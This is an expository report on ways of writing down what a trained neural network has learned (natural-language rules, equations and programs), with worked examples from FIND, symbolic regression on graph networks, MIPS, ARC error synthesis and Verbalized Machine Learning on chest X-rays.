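# Natural language, equations and programs as ways of writing down what a trained model has learned

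## What it means to write down what a model has learned

A neural network learns by adjusting many numerical weights until its outputs fit its training data. People can use the knowledge stored in those weights by running the network, but they cannot read it. Writing it down means producing a statement in a readable language (English sentences, an equation or a short program) that gives the same answers as the network on the cases someone cares about. This effort predates today's large models. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces it to the end of the 1980s, when Gallant built expert systems on top of neural networks and wrote a routine that extracted logical rules from a simple one, so that the system could explain its conclusions.

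### Microscope AI

One reason to want such a statement is explanation. Another is that the network may contain knowledge that no person has. Networks now predict a protein's shape from its sequence, which people cannot do. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) infer that a system that outperforms human-designed tools in a scientific field probably represents something about the world that scientists have not yet discovered.

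Microscope AI is the proposal to extract what a trained network has learned and let people act on it, instead of letting the network act. The idea comes from Chris Olah, who at the time led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks. Nick Cammarata coined the name, and Evan Hubinger set out the idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). Olah thought people worried about AI safety had accepted too easily that somebody must build agents, meaning systems that take actions in the world themselves, despite the dangers. People could instead train a model only to predict, look inside it, and take the actions themselves. His example was a microscope for Google Translate, which would give users the linguistic knowledge that the system relies on to translate, rather than translations.

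Olah had published the underlying idea earlier, in *Visualizing Representations* (2015). He wrote that a network turns data into a more accessible form, much as a telescope does with the sky, so people who study the network learn about the data as well as the network. Hubinger then turned this idea into a two-step procedure in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers first train a predictive model while checking that it doesn't perform optimization, which means searching for whatever best serves some goal. They then study what the model learned and use that to guide human decisions.

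Both steps have problems. A good model of the world should be able to answer questions like "what is the best action for this agent now?", and answering them may require the kind of search that the first step rules out. It is also unclear whether understanding alone is useful enough. Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents. Hubinger thought they might compete where people make a few large decisions, such as in running a company or directing research, but were unlikely to where the work requires fine motor control or many small decisions.

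The proposal doesn't specify what language the knowledge should be written in. Olah imagined something like compilation in reverse, which would turn a network into code that people could understand, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel. Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen, whose work influenced the idea, took a quite different approach in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017). They used a model trained on more than 50,000 fonts, which describes each letter with 40 numbers instead of 4,096 pixels. Subtracting the average numbers of some ordinary fonts from those of some bold ones gives a "bolding vector", and adding that vector to any font's numbers makes the font bolder. The result is better than a crude thickening; in a capital A, for instance, the bar moves down so that the enclosed space stays open. Carter and Nielsen thus had one piece of typographic knowledge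 in two forms. The model can use the vector to draw bolder letters without giving a designer any explanation, while a designer can remember the sentence "keep the enclosed space open" and apply it with a pencil.

### Terms

This report calls the trained network the teacher model, and uses distillation to mean producing a readable rule from it. (Elsewhere in machine learning, distillation usually means training one network on another's outputs.) The medium is the kind of language the rule is written in, which can be natural language, equations or program code. A verbal law is a general rule in ordinary language that a reader can use to predict outputs or outcomes on new cases. A formal law is a formula or a program, and the rules of mathematics or of the programming language determine its output on every input. No such rules determine what a verbal law predicts, so someone has to read it and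 decide what follows from it in each case. When researchers use a language model to do this, that model is called the scoring model, and how well the law appears to predict depends partly on how the scoring model interprets it.

Fidelity measures how closely the law matches the teacher. Zhou writes $f_N$ for the function that the network computes, $f_R$ for the one that the extracted rules compute, and $X$ for a set of test inputs:

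$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \Pr\left[x \in X : f_R(x) \neq f_N(x)\right]$$

Fidelity is the share of test inputs on which the rules and the network agree. The test should include inputs that were not used to find the rules, since otherwise a list of memorized cases would score perfectly. Exact agreement is too strict for numerical outputs, so researchers allow a tolerance or average the error.

### What a law can be about

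People who distil a network may want a law that describes its behaviour, its internal computation, or the world. A sentence that describes one of these well can describe another badly.

A law about behaviour needs only inputs and outputs. In the number game, a player sees a few numbers that fit a hidden rule and judges which other numbers fit it too. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) describes a way to approximate a network's judgements with a small set of readable, weighted hypotheses. After the numbers 8, 80 and 48, the best fit gives "multiples of 8" a weight of 0.26, "ending in 8" 0.24, "evens" 0.17, and smaller weights to others. Each hypothesis adds its weight to the numbers it covers, so 88, which fits all three of these, scores higher than 22, which fits only one. This does not mean that the network contains a list of hypotheses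 or anything like one.

A law about internal computation describes what the network contains. Modular addition shows how this differs from a law of behaviour. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by a third, and that description is already a complete law of behaviour for a network that has mastered it. But as Sharkey and colleagues recount, one small network had learned to do this with a method based on Fourier transforms rather than by carrying digits, and researchers understood the method only in retrospect. A law about internal computation has to mention the network's parts. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), language models propose hypotheses about single components of a network and are instructed to state what the component computes, which input positions it works on, and what it contributes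 downstream.

The goal of microscope AI is to find laws about the world. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) teaches physicists to treat a trained network as a source of conjectures, which they then try to state precisely and prove. One tool for this is symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical expression that fits the network's outputs. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) gives an example from chess, where researchers found concepts in the program AlphaZero that can teach grandmasters something new.

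A statement can accurately describe what a model has learned and still be false about the world. For example, smiling doesn't make a real face more feminine, but Carter and Nielsen mention models of human faces in which adding a smile also makes the face look more feminine, because more women than men were smiling in the training photographs.

Zhou generalized this point. Let $h$ be the correct answer, and define accuracy as fidelity with $h$ in place of $f_N$. When the network gets a case wrong, a rule can't be both accurate and faithful on that case, because correcting the mistake means disagreeing with the network. Several studies had found extracted rules more accurate than the networks they came from, and making such rules perfectly faithful would lower their accuracy to the network's. Zhou advised deciding on the goal first, then ignoring accuracy if the goal is to understand the network,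 or fidelity if the goal is a good, readable predictor.

The second half of that advice is hard to follow in new science. If nobody knows the correct answers yet, agreement with a successful teacher may be the only thing to measure until fresh data come in. *Glyph* (2026) describes a system for discovery from clinical data and reports a measurement of this kind. The researchers took concepts from inside the model that were significantly associated with later disease, generated descriptions of them, and counted a concept as interpretable if its description allowed at least 75% accuracy in a discrimination test. Of the concepts drawn from radiology reports, 88.6% passed on internal data, a rate the researchers had expected, since the reports already describe clinical findings in words. At two outside sites, 76.6% and 86.7% of the descriptions held up. These rates measure how well the descriptions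 match concepts in the model, not whether the concepts predict illness in patients.

### Two functions, each in three media

Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, built more than 2,000 small functions on which to test automatic methods of description. The functions imitate parts of trained networks, and because the researchers made them, the right answer is known in every case. Here is one that takes a number:

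$$f(x) = -4.5\,\tanh\left(\frac{2\pi}{5.9}(x - 5.7)\right) + 5.2$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from −1 to 1 in a smooth S-shape. The minus sign flips the curve, so $f$ starts near 5.2 + 4.5 = 9.7, ends near 5.2 − 4.5 = 0.7, and passes the halfway value 5.2 at $x$ = 5.7. Nearly all of the fall happens as $x$ goes from about 3.6 to 7.8.

In words, the output is about 9.7 for inputs well below 5.7, about 0.7 for inputs well above it, and drops smoothly in between. Anyone can use this description to estimate the output at −50 or 50, but it gives no number at 5 or 6, where the true outputs are 8.05 and 3.81. Adding the exact steepness and shape of the curve would just restate the formula in words.

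The formula preserves every value, but a reader who doesn't know how tanh behaves won't see that it describes a switch from high to low. The constant 2π/5.9 is also misleading, because it looks like the frequency of a wave that repeats every 5.9 units. The tanh function never repeats, and the constant could just as well be written as 1.065.

As code, the same formula takes one line of Python, and a machine can run it. It inherits the formula's obscurity, and of course somebody has to get it right. Schwettmann and colleagues let GPT-4, then a leading language model, query the function on inputs of its choice. It asked for every whole number from −50 to 50, received the outputs for 5 and 6 among them, and wrote a program equivalent to this:

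```python
def f(x):
    if x <= -6:
        return 9.7
    elif x <= 0:
        return 9.7 - 9.0 * ((x + 6) / 6) ** 2
    else:
        return 0.7
```

The fall now lies between −6 and 0. At 5 the program returns 0.7 instead of 8.05. Yet it comes within 0.1 of the true function on 244 of the 257 whole numbers from −128 to 128, the range that FIND allows. Its fidelity at this tolerance is therefore 95%, even though it misplaces the function's only feature. GPT-4's verbal description puts the fall in the same wrong place and adds some noise that does not exist. The mistake came from misreading the outputs, and expressing the result in code or in words did not prevent it.

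The other function takes a word and returns a number between 0 and 1. Some of its outputs:

| Word | Output |
|---|---|
| car | 0.98 |
| bus | 0.98 |
| motorcycle | 0.95 |
| scooter | 0.54 |
| bicycle | 0.41 |
| train | 0.13 |
| boat | 0.0004 |

The researchers made this detector out of words. They told Vicuna-13B, an open language model, to return 1 if the input is related to road transport and 0 otherwise, and they took the model's relative probability of answering 1 as the output. (Vicuna is part of the teacher here. A scoring model would be another language model, reading somebody's description of the detector.)

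The verbal law is that the detector's output is high for words related to road transport and low for the rest. This short description covers even words that nobody has tried, but it doesn't give the size of the output. Scooters and bicycles both use roads, and no reader could get their outputs of 0.54 and 0.41 from the phrase. Even for ten words that people had picked as belonging to road transport, the average output was 0.79, not 1. The wording also affects which words the law covers. GPT-4 described the detector as selective for "ground transportation vehicles", which fits cars and buses just as well but also includes the train.

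With $p_1$ and $p_0$ for the probabilities that Vicuna gives to the answers 1 and 0, the formula is

$$s = \frac{p_1}{p_0 + p_1}$$

It is exact, but it contains nothing about transport. Filling in the two probabilities would require writing out Vicuna's 13 billion parameters, which would just reproduce the unreadable network.

FIND's own code for the detector is exact too. It sends the instruction to Vicuna and does the division. But everything it has to do with roads lies in an English phrase between quotation marks and in the language model that reads it. A program that does without a language model could be a table:

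```python
scores = {"car": 0.98, "bus": 0.98, "motorcycle": 0.95, "scooter": 0.54,
          "bicycle": 0.41, "train": 0.13, "boat": 0.0004}

def detector(word):
    return scores.get(word, 0.0)
```

This has the degrees that the phrase lacks. It also returns 0 for "van", "lorry" and every other word that nobody entered.

Each example favours one medium because the researchers started from a formula in one case and a phrase in the other. If a network is trained on raw data, there may be no short law to write down in any medium.

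There are three general positions on how to write down a law distilled from a trained model. The first is that it should be an equation or a program, because then nobody has to interpret it. The second is that it should be in natural language, which has short names for things like road transport that no formula captures. The third is that it should be in words and code together. Supporters of these positions disagree about how much each medium can express briefly, who decides what a vague rule means, and how to check a rule. They also disagree about whether a verbal law can be complete, meaning that it captures all the predictable variation in its domain, and about which medium people can understand and use.

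## The case for equations and programs

The view that exact knowledge needs a formal language is much older than neural networks. The logician Gottlob Frege introduced a symbolic notation for logic in *Begriffsschrift* (1879). In the preface, he explained that he wanted to find out how much of arithmetic follows from logic alone, which required proofs with no gaps that intuition could fill unnoticed. When he tried to write them in ordinary language, he lost precision as the relations grew more complex, even if he accepted clumsy expressions. His notation leaves out everything that does not affect what follows from what, and its first purpose was to expose unnoticed assumptions in a proof.

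Frege compared ordinary language to the eye and his notation to a microscope. The eye is far more versatile and adaptable, but it fails when scientific work requires sharp resolution. The microscope is perfectly suited to that work, and for that very reason it is useless for everything else. Frege asked only that nobody condemn his notation for being unsuited to other purposes. Few readers at first understood the book that introduced it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege* mentions scholars who attribute this partly to the notation, which is written in two dimensions instead of along a line.

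A century later the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1979), in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, opposed instructing computers in English or Dutch. Supporters expected that people would have less to do if the machine did more of the work of understanding. Dijkstra replied that the total amount of work isn't fixed, because both sides also have to communicate across the interface between them, and a badly chosen interface can make more work for both. He thought the strictness of formal texts was justified because manipulating them requires following only a few simple rules, and those rules exclude nonsense that people can hardly avoid in their native tongues. He thought the "naturalness" of a native tongue was just the ease with which people can use it to make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

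Dijkstra's evidence was a brief history of mathematics. He argued that Greek mathematics got stuck because it stayed verbal and pictorial, and that European mathematics advanced quickly once Viète, Descartes, Leibniz and later Boole gave it symbols. This is thin support for a claim about every subject, since symbols work best in mathematics. He also guessed that machines that understood native tongues would be extremely hard to build. That guess has failed, since language models now turn English requests into working code, but his point that nonsense can go unnoticed in natural language doesn't depend on it.

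Formulas and programs appeal to people distilling a network because a computer can measure their fidelity without anyone having to interpret them. If a formula or program is wrong, it is wrong at specific inputs, as GPT-4's program for the tanh function was at an input of 5.

### From a graph network to a formula

A direct search for a formula that fits a large network soon becomes hopeless, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of variables and operators. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, found a way to break the search up. Their teacher model was a graph network, which represents a system as objects joined by links. For particles that attract or repel one another, it predicts the acceleration of particle $i$ as

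$$a_i = \phi^v\Big(v_i,\ \sum_{j \neq i} \phi^e(v_i, v_j)\Big)$$

Here $v_i$ lists the position, mass and other properties of particle $i$. One small network, $\phi^e$, turns each pair of particles into a list of numbers called a message. Another, $\phi^v$, turns the sum of the messages that reach a particle into an acceleration. Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, with forces in place of messages, although the training data contained accelerations but no forces.

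The researchers first choose a network whose parts match the structure of the problem and train it as a whole. They then fit a formula to each part separately, replace the parts with the formulas, and readjust the formulas' constants on the data. Fitting the parts separately makes the search feasible. If each of two functions has a billion candidate formulas, a joint search covers $10^{18}$ combinations, while two separate searches cover two billion formulas in total.

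The messages had 100 components, too many to compare with a force that has two or three. Cranmer and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the size of the components (an L1 penalty), which pushes most of them toward zero. They then tested whether the most active components were weighted sums of the true force's components. For particles on springs in two dimensions, the fit was 0.032 without the penalty and 1.000 with it, where 1 is perfect. The penalty failed for charged particles in two dimensions, giving a fit of 0.004, while a network with only two message components reached 0.947.

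Symbolic regression then turned messages into formulas. The program Eureqa combines expressions at random and keeps the fitter ones, much as natural selection does, and returns a candidate at each level of complexity. The researchers took the candidate at which the logarithm of the error fell most for each unit of added complexity. For the springs, apart from rounding and a tiny constant, they got

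$$\phi^e_1 \approx (0.60\,\Delta x + 1.37\,\Delta y)\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right)$$

where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the horizontal and vertical displacements between two particles and $r$ is the distance. This is zero at $r = 1$. A spring with a rest length of 1 exerts no force at that distance, and the formula has the right shape at other distances too. The coefficients 0.60 and 1.37 mean only that the message measures the force along a slanted axis and in its own units.

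In these simulations the researchers knew the answer beforehand. For dark matter they did not. Dark matter clumps into halos, and the task was to predict the overdensity $\delta$ at each halo, which is 0 where the density is average and 1 where it is twice the average. The data were 215,854 halos from one simulation of the universe, each linked to its neighbours, 71 of them on average. The trained network's messages had only one informative component, and from it the researchers extracted a new formula:

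$$\hat\delta_i = C_1 + \frac{e_i}{C_2 + C_3 M_i}, \qquad e_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{C_4 + M_j}{C_5 + (C_6\,|\mathbf{r}_i - \mathbf{r}_j|)^{C_7}}$$

$M$ is a halo's mass, $\mathbf{r}$ its position, and the $C$s are fitted constants. Each neighbour contributes to the sum according to its mass, and less the farther away it is. The formula's average error was 0.0882, against 0.121 for one that scientists designed by hand.

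Cranmer and colleagues then repeated the whole procedure without the densest fifth of the halos, those with $\delta$ above 1. They got a formula of the same form and tested it on the halos they had left out.

| | Average error, training halos | Average error, densest halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

On the dense halos, the formula becomes more accurate by matching the network less closely, which is the conflict Zhou described. Its constants also came from the data rather than the network. The result is therefore better evidence that short formulas can serve as laws about the world than that they can record what a network has computed. It also rests on one simulation and one way of dividing the data.

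Others have since made this 2020 method easier to use. *Symbolic Distillation of GNNs*, a worked demonstration in the SymTorch software library, reproduces the particle experiments and adds pruning as another way to get sparse messages.

### From hidden states to Python

A single formula has no loop and no memory, which makes it a poor medium for a procedure like column addition. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, extended distillation to programs. Their system, MIPS, starts from a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state $h$, from each step to the next:

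$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i)$$

MIPS first looks for the smallest network that does the task perfectly. It then rewrites the weights in a simpler form, which is possible because many different sets of weights compute the same function. Next it records the hidden states. On tasks with bits or integers, these tend to fall into tight clusters, and MIPS labels each cluster with bits or integers. This turns the functions $f$ and $g$ into lookup tables, and symbolic regression finds a short formula for each. A template supplies the loop and the rest of the Python.

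For the addition of two binary numbers, 10,000 hidden states fell into just four clusters, which two bits can label. MIPS produced a program equivalent to this one, which has clearer names and a shorter loop:

```python
def add(first, second):
    carry = 0
    digits = []
    for p, q in zip(first, second):
        digits.append(p ^ q ^ carry)
        carry = p + q + carry > 1
    return digits
```

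The variables `p` and `q` are the current digits of the two numbers, and `^` gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. To add 3 and 1, the program starts from the right. The digits 1 and 1 give 0 and a carry. Then 1 and 0 with the carry give 0 and another carry, which becomes the final 1. The output 0, 0, 1 is binary 4 written backwards. Engineers call this method the ripple-carry adder. Nobody had supplied it, and Michaud and colleagues then proved by hand, with a verification tool, that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly.

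MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, was given examples of each task and three attempts, and solved 30. Only 19 tasks were solved by both. The 13 that only MIPS solved include binary addition, the difference between consecutive numbers, and motion under gravity. The 11 that only GPT-4 Turbo solved include the running maximum and minimum.

The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo is out of date, because language models have become far better at code since January 2024. The count also overstates how well MIPS learns algorithms, since the researchers had dropped every task on which no recurrent network reached perfect accuracy. MIPS failed on some tasks because noise put wrong integers into a few entries of the lookup table, which defeated the search for an exact formula even though a person could still guess the intended rule. It failed on others, such as finding the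 most common digit so far, because the network used continuous quantities, which do not fall into clusters.

### Proposing programs and running them

Researchers can now also ask a language model for a plausible program and run it to see whether it works. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) did this with thousands of wrong answers to ARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid.

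Behavior-Conditioned Symbolic Synthesis starts from a program that solves a puzzle correctly. A language model receives this program, the puzzle's grids and one wrong answer, and proposes 15 edits meant to produce that answer, each changing at most two, four or eight lines. A computer runs every edited program and discards those that fail to reproduce the answer, allowing up to two mismatched cells in grids of ten cells or more. In one puzzle, the solver should colour every shape blue except the least common one, which becomes red. The most frequent wrong answer matches a program that colours the rightmost shape red instead, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third.

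After LeGris and colleagues removed near-misses, blank grids and copied grids, the method captured 49.1% of 7,402 human errors. On the half of the puzzles that ARC designates for training, it captured 52.5%. An exhaustive search through more than 16 million single-line changes to the same programs captured 25.8%. The gap is partly due to the language model being allowed to change more than one line, so it doesn't measure only how well the model chose changes. But with 15 proposals per answer, the language model also recovered 89% of what the exhaustive search had found.

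The researchers applied the method to two reasoning models as well, one of them at three levels of effort. All figures here are for the training puzzles:

| Solver | Puzzles solved | Errors captured |
|---|---|---|
| People, first attempt | 59.9% | 52.5% (all attempts) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 54.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 59.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 62.8% |

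The weaker models' errors were easier to reproduce but no more sensible. At low effort, 20.2% of the programs fitted some but not all of a puzzle's examples, compared with 40.0% for Qwen.

Each program has to match only one grid, which is a weak test of a general rule. LeGris and colleagues ran the programs on the examples that the human solvers had seen, and for 22.6% of the human errors the programs reproduced at least one example. For the rest, the method alone can't determine whether people followed a rule that fitted none of the examples or the program produces the same grid by a different rule.

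Dijkstra's argument for formal languages is still useful now that machines accept English. A language model can propose faulty programs, because running them filters out the ones that don't work. Eiter, Higuera Ruiz and Oetsch (2026) take a similar approach in *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering*. They prompt a language model for logical rules that help a system answer questions about images, run the rules on examples, and return any errors to the model for repair. A few examples were enough to get correct rules.

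### Reading a formula off the weights

The methods so far all search for a law that matches something in the teacher or its outputs. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, trains a network that one can read directly as a formula. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant called the bias, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. When the weights are −1, 0 or 1 and the bias is a suitable whole number, the neuron computes a connective of Łukasiewicz logic, in which statements can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1. With two inputs of weight 1, a bias of −1 gives this logic's "and", and a bias of 0 gives its "or":

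$$x \otimes y = \max(0,\ x + y - 1), \qquad x \oplus y = \min(1,\ x + y)$$

On MONK-3, a standard small classification problem, one training run took six iterations and ended in the formula

$$F = \neg(\text{body\_shape} \oplus \text{jacket\_colour})$$

It classifies 97.2% of the test cases correctly. Its fidelity needs no measuring, because the formula is the network in another notation.

Across six datasets, the MONK-3 formula was the only one that Leandro could read off entirely without approximation. On two artificial formulas, where the right answer was known, the same kind of training recovered it exactly in one of ten trials for the first and five of ten for the second. The difficulty is forcing the weights to whole numbers without making the predictions worse. The MONK-3 formula also can't be understood on its own. The network has a separate yes-or-no input for each body shape and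 each jacket colour, and the printed formula doesn't specify which shape or colour it means, so a reader has to find that out elsewhere.

### Several programs for one answer

More than one program can reproduce the same error exactly. LeGris and colleagues found a median of two different programs for each distinct human error, and four or more for a quarter of the errors. They also planted 148 errors of their own by editing correct programs, so they knew which program had produced each wrong grid. With up to three edits, the method found some program for all but one of these grids, but it found the one that had produced the grid in only about two thirds of cases.

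In one of their examples, isolated cells should grow into three-by-three squares of a new colour, but in the answer given, the middle cell keeps its old colour. A program can produce this answer by recolouring only the background cells around the middle one, or by drawing the outline of the square without filling it in. The two programs produce identical grids but describe different mistakes. In the first, the solver applied the right step to too few cells, and in the second, the solver left out a step.

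MIPS has the same problem inside the network. There are 24 ways to assign two-bit labels to four clusters, and MIPS picks the one that gives the shortest program. For the task of summing the last five numbers, Michaud and colleagues print two programs for the same network. One stores the last five numbers and adds them. The other is also precise, but a reader can't learn much from it because it starts from constants such as 198, −11 and 483 and updates five variables that have no obvious meaning. They obtained this second program without simplifying the weights first.

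A formalist can answer that precise rival explanations are at least easy to compare. If two programs give different outputs on some new grid, a computer can find that grid, and the researcher can test the model or the person on it. If the programs agree on every input, the researcher has to choose between them by simplicity, which depends on the notation. LeGris and colleagues report, for example, that on the training puzzles the programs for human errors were 19.1% shorter than the correct programs, against 5.2% for programs made in the same way to reproduce correct answers. They took this as evidence that people oversimplify. But they counted lines in one programming language and compared them with one of many possible correct programs, and they acknowledge that the measure depends on that choice. The same effect on the other half of the puzzles, where a language model had written the correct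 programs, strengthens the finding.

### Copying outputs and describing the computation

As with modular addition, a program can reproduce everything a network does and still work differently inside. In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) evolve sets of if-then rules from medical classifiers. The search maximizes fidelity in Zhou's sense, the share of inputs on which a rule set agrees with the network, and doesn't use the network's weights. Some of the rule sets outperformed their networks, particularly on unusual cases, so they must have disagreed with the networks on some inputs.

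Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, calls this a fundamental flaw of copying outputs, because nothing guarantees that the copy uses the features the network learned. Wetzel's alternative looks for the quantity on which a neuron's output depends. Suppose a network classifies points by their distance from the centre, so that the relevant quantity is $g = x^2 + y^2$. The neuron is unlikely to contain $g$ itself. It will contain some distorted version $f = \phi(g)$, where $\phi$ is a function that one can undo, and a formula fitted to $f$ would have to reproduce the distortion as well. But the gradients, which point in the direction of steepest change, satisfy

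$$\nabla f = \phi'(g)\,\nabla g$$

so they lie along the same line whatever the distortion. Wetzel therefore searches for a formula whose gradients line up with the network's, and ignores how long they are. This recovers what the neuron responds to. It leaves open how the earlier layers compute it, and Wetzel accordingly classes the method as functional and not mechanistic.

MIPS captures more of what happens inside the network, since the carry bit in its adder corresponds to a difference between clusters of states that the network passes through. But the rule for updating the carry is a short formula that fits a lookup table, and the network may compute the same table differently. Leandro's formula does follow the weights, but it requires a network that had the right weights to begin with.

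Whether a formula or program reflects what the network computes matters more for some uses than for others. Cosmologists can test the dark-matter formula on other halos, and if it holds there, it matters little whether the graph network computed anything like it. It matters more to an engineer who wants to predict what a network will do on an untried input. A program that has matched the network so far will give an exact answer for that input, but the network may give a different one.

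## The case for natural language

Radiologists describe a hazy patch on a chest X-ray as an "opacity". The word is easy to use but would be very hard to turn into a formula over the image's pixels. Supporters of natural language argue that a network may have learned to respond to things like this, which people already have names for. A rule that uses those names can be short because its reader already knows what they mean.

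Verbal rules used to be hard to test because only people could apply them. Checking one against thousands of cases was slow, and nonsense could go unnoticed, as Dijkstra complained. Now a language model can apply the rule to every case while a computer counts the errors, so researchers can test a verbal rule much as they test a program, by running it.

### The prompt as the model's parameter

Xiao, Bamler and colleagues (2024), in *Verbalized Machine Learning*, built a way of learning on this idea. They treat a language model with a text prompt as a function

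$$\hat{y} = f_{\text{model}}(x;\ \theta)$$

where $x$ is a case, $\hat{y}$ the predicted answer, and $\theta$ the text of the rule. The language model's own weights never change. The text does the job that weights do in ordinary machine learning, so training the model means rewriting the text, and the text has to be something people can understand.

Training uses two kinds of calls to a language model. In the first, the "learner" receives the current text and one case and returns an answer. The learner is the scoring model here, and $\theta$ is the verbal law. After a batch of $M$ cases, usually ten, the "optimizer" receives the cases, the learner's answers, the correct answers $y$ and the current text, and writes a new text:

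$$\theta_i = f_{\text{opt}}\big(\{x_m, \hat{y}_m, y_m\}_{m=1}^{M},\ \theta_{i-1};\ \psi\big)$$

The symbol $\psi$ stands for the optimizer's fixed instructions, such as to give its reasons and keep the rule under 100 words. The optimizer doesn't need a numerical score. When it was given the exact average error in one task, the results did not improve and may have worsened. The researchers suggest that a single number contains too little information about which cases went wrong.

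Xiao and colleagues claim several advantages for this over adjusting weights. Users can add what they already know by writing a sentence. The optimizer gives a reason for every change, and it can change the kind of rule as well as the numbers in it. It first proposed a straight line for noisy points from a quadratic curve, then switched to a quadratic after finding that the line fitted badly. A verbal law can therefore contain a formula when a formula is the best description.

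These experiments gave the optimizer correct answers. To distil a network, one would give the optimizer the network's outputs instead and keep the rest of the procedure the same.

### A training run on chest X-rays

The most realistic of the experiments used GPT-4o, a model that can read images, to detect pneumonia. There were 100 training images and 100 test images, half of each set showing pneumonia, and training took 50 steps. In one version, the starting text said only that the input was an image and the answer had to be 0 or 1. The optimizer had to work out from the labels what the two classes were. With no rule to apply, the learner got 4 of the first 10 images right. The rule then developed like this:

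| Written after step | When to answer 1 (pneumonia) |
|---|---|
| 1 | "irregular shapes, unexpected opacities, or non-uniform patterns" that suggest disease |
| 2 | "significant opacity", or patterns that differ considerably from normal anatomy |
| 3 | "substantial opacity, masses", or shapes that indicate severe disease |
| 4 | "substantial, well-defined opacities or masses" that indicate severe disease |
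| 49 | Distinct opacities or masses, visible fluid, asymmetry, an irregular heart shape, or several small opacities |

The early changes mostly made the rule stricter, because the learner kept finding pneumonia in healthy lungs. The rules written after steps 2 and 3 each got 7 of the next 10 images right. Accuracy on the test images reached 74%, with a margin of error of about nine points because the test was small. When the researchers put the labelled training images in the prompt without any rule, the best of five attempts got 48%, which is no better than guessing. Using the examples to write a rule therefore worked better than just showing them to the model.

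The late rule was still poorly drafted. One clause assigned "minor deviations in symmetry" to pneumonia, and the next sentence assigned "slight deviations" to healthy lungs.

Another version began with an extra sentence saying that the images were X-rays for identifying pneumonia. It learned faster and ended up more accurate, and its rule used medical terms such as "air bronchograms". Xiao and colleagues argue that doctors could check a rule like this. They would find things to correct, because by step 50 the rule listed findings based on a persistent cough, which an X-ray can't show, and on rapidly changing patterns, which would take at least two X-rays to show.

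The optimizer's explanations need checking too. At the second step, the learner made one error in ten images, finding pneumonia in a healthy lung. But the optimizer wrote that the rule was missing mild cases and widened it to include them. The next batch had four false alarms. Still, anyone can find this mistake by reading the log, which would be impossible if the log were only a list of changes to a network's weights.

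The method worked better on simpler tasks. Given lists of four digits, it found the rule that a 0 in first place means one class and a 0 in last place means the other, and it classified every test case correctly. It reached 97% accuracy on handwritten 4s and 9s. The rule for these images first described visual features such as a "single loop" and later just named the digits, which was enough because the language model had already learned what a 4 looks like.

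### Where the method struggled

Results varied a lot between runs. In five runs on separating two clusters of points on a plane, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with test accuracies of 100%, 70%, 100%, 10% and 95%. Some runs on the quadratic curve got stuck on a straight line. In one failed X-ray run, the optimizer described a two-layer neural network without giving any weights, so the description couldn't be used to classify an image.

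Long lists of numbers were also a problem. With the open model Llama-3-70B, average accuracy on the cluster task fell unevenly from 87% with two numbers per point to 56% with ten. Arithmetic was another problem. On points from a sine wave, with a hint that the pattern was periodic, Llama-3-70B had an average squared error of 0.74 within the training range and 11.2 outside it. When the learner could run Python, the error fell to 0.00001 in both ranges. Oddly, GPT-4o computed a sine function more accurately from a description in words than from the formula.

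These models are from 2024, and newer ones are much better at arithmetic and at following instructions. The researchers compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 and found that the larger models learned faster. But a better model may not fix every fault. On the cluster task, one run found a perfect rule at the first step (one class has positive $x$, the other negative). The optimizer kept revising it, and by step 80 the rule had become a deep decision tree. All the experiments were small, with fewer than 200 training examples each.

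### Prose as a program

Xiao and colleagues compare a language model to a general-purpose computer. Some early computers had to be rewired for each new kind of calculation. A stored-program computer, the design associated with John von Neumann, keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data, so one machine can do any calculation that someone writes a program for. In the analogy, a network trained for a single task is like the machine with fixed wiring, while a language model is like the general-purpose computer, with the prompt as its program. The prompt contains both the rule and the case as text, just as the computer's memory contains both instructions and data as numbers.

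On this view, writing a verbal law is a kind of programming, in a language that already has words such as "opacity" and "road transport". Some people have switched from code to natural language because of this vocabulary, including Jeremy Berman, who replaced Python with English in a system for solving ARC puzzles.

A prompt and a program can both fail to do what their writer intended, but the analogy has a weak point because the function a prompt produces also depends on which language model reads it. *LLMs as Function Approximators* (Schlangen, 2024), which also treats a language model as a machine for producing functions from descriptions, makes this precise by separating the function the writer intended, $f^*$, from the function the prompt actually produces, $\hat{f}$.

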